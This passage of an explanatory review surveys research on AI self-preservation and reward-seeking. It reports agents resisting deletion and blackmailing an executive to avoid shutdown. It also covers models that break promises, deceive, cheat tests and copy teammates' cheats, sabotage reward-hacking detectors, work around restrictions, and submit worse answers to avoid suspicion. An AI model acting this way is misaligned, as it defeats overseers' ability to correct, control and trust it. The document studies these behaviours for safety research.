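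| Resisting an order to uninstall itself and delete its memory | 10% | 54% if the memory also holds a free clinic's only copy of its notes |
| Resisting a cost cut | 51% if it removes the agent | 64% if it removes an ordinary tool |

In the first two rows, agents behaved worse when the result would affect them. Neither unfinished work nor unclear instructions easily explains why an agent would fail a test more often to avoid deletion. The other two rows give reason not to read every refusal as self-preservation. An agent that won't erase a clinic's notes may be protecting patients, and the agents that defended an ordinary tool never mentioned their own fate.

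The two reasons agents gave for resisting also responded to different changes. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode that kept the agent's data, the share of runs in which agents resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the cases where agents cited the task and left the others unchanged. A stated reason may not be the actual one, but if the agents had been inventing reasons at random, the two kinds of case wouldn't have responded so differently to these changes.

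Resistance aimed at finishing a task fits means-end reasoning well, but resistance to deletion is harder to classify. An agent with lasting goals has a reason to avoid deletion, which would end all its future work, but a model could also be imitating stories in which computers fear deletion. The evidence also conflicts. Zhang and colleagues note that a warning of permanent termination had no clear effect on shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. In Palisade's experiment, however, telling models that they would never run again modestly increased resistance among those that already resisted.

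### Blackmail and stories about AI

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave sixteen models control of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down at 5pm and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The researchers also tested two possible motives separately. According to Zhang and colleagues, a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction was enough to make models leak confidential documents, even when the models faced no threat of replacement. The threat of replacement alone was also enough to make models act harmfully.

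The leaks fit the convergence thesis, since a model could leak documents to serve a goal that its company had abandoned. The replacement result fits less well, because the emails in that condition said that the new system had the same goals, so a model that cared only about those goals had little reason to resist being replaced. It might have distrusted the emails, valued its own survival, or imitated how AIs behave in thrillers.

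*Lessons from a Chimp* raises another possibility, that the researchers themselves led the models to the behaviour they reported. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare such studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimp called Washoe caused great excitement by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But researchers tended to write down the impressive signs and leave out the rest. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimp, Nim, he found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

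Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming AI: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and language that attributes beliefs and desires to models without good grounds. One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. They also note that the scenario in the blackmail study ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that models sometimes justified the blackmail by citing their value to the company, and suggests that they may have been solving a problem that had only one solution.

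This criticism seriously weakens the case for reading 96% as an estimate of what models do at work. It does less damage to the claim that models *can* choose blackmail without being asked, because a single clear case would establish that. There is also some evidence that the models weren't just playing along with what they took to be a game. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the emails were real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. But runs weren't randomly assigned to these two groups, so whatever made the model treat the emails as real may also have made it more likely to blackmail the executive.

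Anthropic now favours imitation as the explanation. In heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company says the behaviour originally came from internet text "portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers tried to correct it. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that training on safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. According to heise, Anthropic said that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in the test.

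Good stories could reduce blackmail even if bad stories hadn't caused it, because training can suppress a behaviour whatever its origin. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that text alone can teach a model to argue for its survival. After training on single answers that argued against shutdown, for example because unfinished work would be lost, models defended their own continuation in longer conversations across 36 scenarios. Arguing is milder than blackmail, though. In one conversation that the judge rated 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued for its survival but neither refused nor deceived anyone.

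University of California researchers found that models would also act to keep other models running, and did so more when they knew that other models were present in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models may be copying patterns in human data, since people protect loved ones and even strangers (Fortune, 2026). Means-end reasoning is a less natural explanation for this behavior unless the other model is useful for the task.

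Success on the blackmail test may not carry over to other situations. Anthropic later found agents in simulated workplaces altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Claude Haiku 5.5 was released well after Anthropic reported perfect scores, yet it had one of the highest rates in *SurvAIval*, at 61%, mostly because it delayed or handed back decisions. Biyani and colleagues warn that published scenarios can also end up in training data. A model may then learn how to behave in a scenario about an executive's affair without learning much about accepting replacement.

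### One model at sixteen stages

If means-end reasoning is responsible, training that rewards models for getting results might strengthen it. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether models trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models trained on human feedback. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned and deceiving people. Another model judges whether each answer expresses an instrumental goal.

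In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at sixteen stages of its training. The stages included training on preferences between answers, which resembles training on human feedback, followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Testing a single model avoids a problem with comparing separate models, which can't isolate the effect of training because the models usually differ in size, data and much else.

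| Stage of training | Answers that expressed an instrumental goal |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised the rate at first, then lowered it to well below its starting level. This counts against the view that more training on outcomes always makes a model more inclined to seek power. But a model solving maths and programming problems with checkable answers has few chances to gain anything by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, so the result may not hold for agents trained on long projects.

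The percentages are also rough. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at step 200, but on 88% of the final model's answers. The researchers cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, so if the later versions reasoned longer, the cutoff may have hidden more of their plans from the judge. The benchmark also scores what models write, which may differ from what they do. In *SurvAIval*, agents' statements matched their actions in only 43% of the cases of self-preservation. In another 35%, the agent promised to take the step its employer needed but never took it.

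### Changing the goal and keeping the story

Most of these experiments vary the situation but keep the agent's goal the same. The convergence thesis is about agents with *different* final goals, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that showing an act to be useful for one task doesn't establish convergence across goals. A better test would keep the situation the same and vary the goal. For example, two agents could read the same emails about their deletion this evening, where one has to finish a report by tomorrow morning and the other has to free as much computing power as possible for another team, which its own deletion would help it do.

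An agent that reasons from ends to means should resist deletion only if it has the report to write. An agent that imitates stories should resist with or without the report, because the emails are equally dramatic in both cases. An agent that is confused about which instruction takes priority should also resist only if it has the report, because otherwise its instructions don't conflict. To distinguish confusion from means-end reasoning, the researchers could tell the agent with the report plainly that deletion takes priority. If it had only been confused, it would comply.

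Zhang and colleagues came close to such a test by varying how valuable the agent was said to be compared with its alternatives. An agent that cared only about the work should give way more readily to a better replacement. Describing the agent as less valuable did not significantly change how often it blocked the outcome its employer needed.

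## What training for task success does to a model's other values

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to fix bugs. The model attempts each task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Out of 100 attempts at a hard bug, perhaps three repair the program, seven edit the test so that it passes, and 90 fail. If the grader checks only whether the test passes, training strengthens both the repairs and the cheating, along with the reasoning that led to each. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this as selection within a model. A pattern of thought grows stronger the more it leads to behaviour that gets it selected, though its likelihood before training also matters.

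After many such updates, the model might still object to cheating but care more about passing (displacement), or it might have stopped objecting (value change). Researchers couldn't tell from its scores which had happened. They also couldn't tell whether the model wanted only to pass, or wanted some kind of power that passing could bring.

### Setting the grader against everyone else

A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to please its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI gave models false beliefs about what the grader and others prefer (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They generated thousands of memos, news articles and style guides from a fictional world. In one version of this world,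 OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code that builds lists in a single expression, while users prefer explicit loops. The researchers trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. The more each copy's code followed the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking they judged the model to be.

The researchers had first tried teaching models about one party at a time, but the models tended to assume that the other parties wanted the same thing. They also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model may recognise that as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it.

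Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of three opponents: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set two of these opponents against each other, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

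A loop harms nobody, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
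|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure and worked out that the tests would fail if it kept its promise. It called its plan "explicit deception" and then carried it out. Results were similar in a second test, which gave models an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

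The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader favored finishing the task changed little. The model became mostly honest when it learned that the grader favored honesty.

The grader's growing influence is evidence that training changed the model's values, since it strengthened a concern that was weak in the early version. It is harder to tell whether the late version had also stopped caring about honesty. It kept most of its promises when it thought the grader would reward honesty, but a model that did not care about honesty would do that too. A better test would use a grader that scored the honest and dishonest routes equally. A model that still cared a little about honesty would then take the honest route, just as the robot with *w* = 1 goes round the vase when the longer route is reliable enough.

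In these tests the model sought a high score and had no power to gain. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can seek reward as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Their method doesn't distinguish between these motives, although they would lead to different behaviour once graders no longer influenced the model.

The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. vigji found no such effect, which fits the result Alparslan and colleagues got with a small Olmo model. So rewarding outcomes doesn't always produce a reward-seeker, and it isn't clear which differences between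 the o3 and Olmo 3 training runs matter.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by changing the tests. On short Python tasks, the grader's supposed preference shifted the choice of coding style by 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and by 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so learning to cheat seems to have made both models more responsive to graders' preferences in general, though to very different degrees.

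### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

More varied mazes would probably have helped the key-collecting agent, but more varied training may strengthen reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards can be useful in any environment.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It plays a similar role to the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads through a population. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

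A much simpler calculation with invented figures shows why this might happen. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either through a habit that works only there or by working out what the grader checks. At first the local habit is 100 times as likely as the general method. Both score well, so each round of training raises the weight of the general method by 10% in every environment, and also raises the weight of the local habit by 10% in the environment where the round takes place. The developer can run 100 rounds in total and divides them equally among the environments.

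| Number of environments | Final weight of each local habit | Final weight of the general method | How often the model uses the general method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,378,000 | about 13,800 | 1% |
| 2 | about 11,700 | about 13,800 | 54% |
| 4 | about 1,080 | about 13,800 | 93% |
| 10 | about 260 | about 13,800 | 98% |

If the local habits had started out 10,000 times as likely as the general method, instead of 100 times, the general method would have needed 30 environments to overtake them. *Physics of RL* presents an earlier toy model with the same kind of trade-off. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates.

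My figures assume that what the model learns about one grader carries over completely to the others, which surely overstates the transfer. They also leave out the motive of trying to do what the user actually wants, which training also strengthens in every environment. Reward-seeking does better than that motive only where the grader scores something other than what the developer intended, so developers have reason to fix their graders as well as vary their tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives that training could favour about equally, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

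The prediction is about a change in values, in which a model comes to care about scores. The same reasoning would apply to a desire for computing power or wider access, if gaining them raised scores in most environments. Whether training favours seeking power would then depend on how often power helps with the training tasks and whether the graders penalise models for taking it.

### From cheating to sabotage

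Learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves in other situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied *reward hacking*, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. They taught a model about some ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used in developing Claude. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

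A stronger desire for high scores could explain the original cheating, but not why the model would help a malicious user who had no influence on its score. That desire displacing other values therefore can't fully explain the model's behaviour, and the result is the best evidence so far that training for success can change a model's values well beyond the training tasks. Sabotaging the detector is closer to the behaviour Omohundro predicted, because a model that expects to cheat again is better off if nobody can catch it. However, the sabotage would have weakened people's control over the model without gaining it any resources.

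The researchers found three measures that reduced the spread of misconduct, including stopping the model from cheating during training and making its safety training more varied. Ordinary chat-based safety training had made the model behave well in similar conversations, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

The third measure, *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. If cheating by itself had caused the other misconduct, permission shouldn't have made much difference, so it seems to have mattered whether the model was breaking a rule when it cheated. A model that is repeatedly rewarded for breaking rules may learn to behave like an agent with bad values in general, while one that cheats with permission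 may learn something narrower.

Redwood Research suggests that inoculation prompting, which gives a model permission to cheat during training, can help preserve good motives. Without that permission, a model that cares about its instructions scores lower than one that doesn't, so training pushes against caring about them. Permission lets the model cheat while still doing what it was told, so it can score well without ceasing to care about its instructions. Højmark and colleagues consider the method only a partial remedy, and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

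### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

A model can also become much more likely to cheat without any further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test no correct program could pass. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or break its instructions by cheating to pass the test. When OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. In teams that shared a record of all submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

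The models' learned parameters stayed fixed throughout, so the effect did not come from training a value out of them. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose record had been empty. The effect faded quickly once the context changed, with the rate falling to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

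The agents may have still cared about the rule but cared more about passing the test, which would be displacement. Or they may have concluded that the rule no longer applied, in which case only their beliefs had changed. There is good evidence that beliefs played a part. Among agents with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when Vaid left that sentence out. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat cut copying from 96% to 68%.

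But 68% is still high for agents that knew the cheat had failed an audit. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 cheated anyway. Those agents probably did not think they had permission. They may have copied the cheat because it showed them how to pass a test they had failed in every honest attempt. That fits displacement better, since the agents followed the rule more often when they could not see a working cheat.

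Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This suggests that a concern for the rules can survive training for success at coding, at least under this kind of pressure. However, in a study that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how models rank may depend on the setting.

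Vaid then placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours and submissions were unlabelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after it started to 30% three rounds later. The rate reached 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

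Cheating therefore spread by imitation rather than by selection, which would have required the agents to reproduce. A developer who tested each agent alone would have missed most of it. The agents that cheated passed the test but gained no power or other benefit.

### Working around restrictions

Similar behavior has occurred outside experiments. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Usually the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

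When a model works around a technical restriction to finish a task, this doesn't show that task success has displaced its other values, unless there is evidence that it took the restriction as a prohibition. Similarly, a person who climbs over a locked gate may have decided that getting to work mattered more than the lock, or may have assumed that someone forgot to open it.

The evidence is better for some earlier incidents, in which Claude models took offensive actions that could affect real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. If its reasoning reflected its beliefs, the model gave this harm too little weight to stop, which fits displacement much better than misunderstanding. In some of the incidents,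 models tried to stop the task, which suggests that their other values hadn't disappeared.

These models apparently took access because it was useful for the exercise, not to gain power for its own sake. Anthropic found that they never pursued anything outside their exercises, coordinated with other agents, or concealed evidence of their actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes monitoring that found models exploiting mistakes in how staff had set up their test environments, though none of this compromised outside systems.

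Models sometimes hide the evidence of what they did. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained the correct answers to a task without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This was also an attempt to get a good result, but it involved gaining access and avoiding detection, two of the steps that writers on power-seeking worry about.

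### Training other values back in

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a grader scores highly, which can include honesty. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, and used them to train models with rewards for traits including truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility. The training produced broad improvements on several alignment benchmarks.

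Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model improved in areas outside its training and became harder to corrupt with prompts that told it to adopt a bad persona. Results on other models were much weaker, which they attributed mainly to the quality of their own training data and to newer models having less room for improvement. So in at least one model, good conduct learned from training on outcomes generalized beyond the training tasks, as bad conduct learned in Anthropic's coding environments had.

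In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten specific failures in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking. The researchers defined power-seeking as taking harmful actions, or acquiring things covertly, for an advantage the model didn't need. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, then tried to improve its scores on three to five benchmarks. A method didn't count if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

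For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held in conversations where another AI tried to provoke misconduct. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements didn't generalise, which fits Anthropic's finding that more varied safety training works better. The best methods also beat proposals from experienced human researchers, though the researchers couldn't revise theirs after seeing results.

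These agents were themselves working for a high score, and monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 research runs. Some agents built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded those runs.

The improvements show that training can reduce power-seeking and reward hacking without making a model much less capable, so task success and other values needn't always conflict. They don't show how much weight the model gives the restored values. A model that passes a benchmark might still act against them when more is at stake, like the coffee robot with its vase.

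Retraining may also have taught a model only that graders now want honesty. When the late version of o3 believed that graders wanted honesty, it broke its promise in just 9% of runs, so it would have looked fairly honest on an ordinary benchmark. This is less of a worry for very small models, which are probably worse at working out how people will grade them. For larger models, developers could repeat the experiment with conflicting documents after the safety training. A model that values honesty for its own sake should keep its promise even when it believes the grader would rather it didn't.
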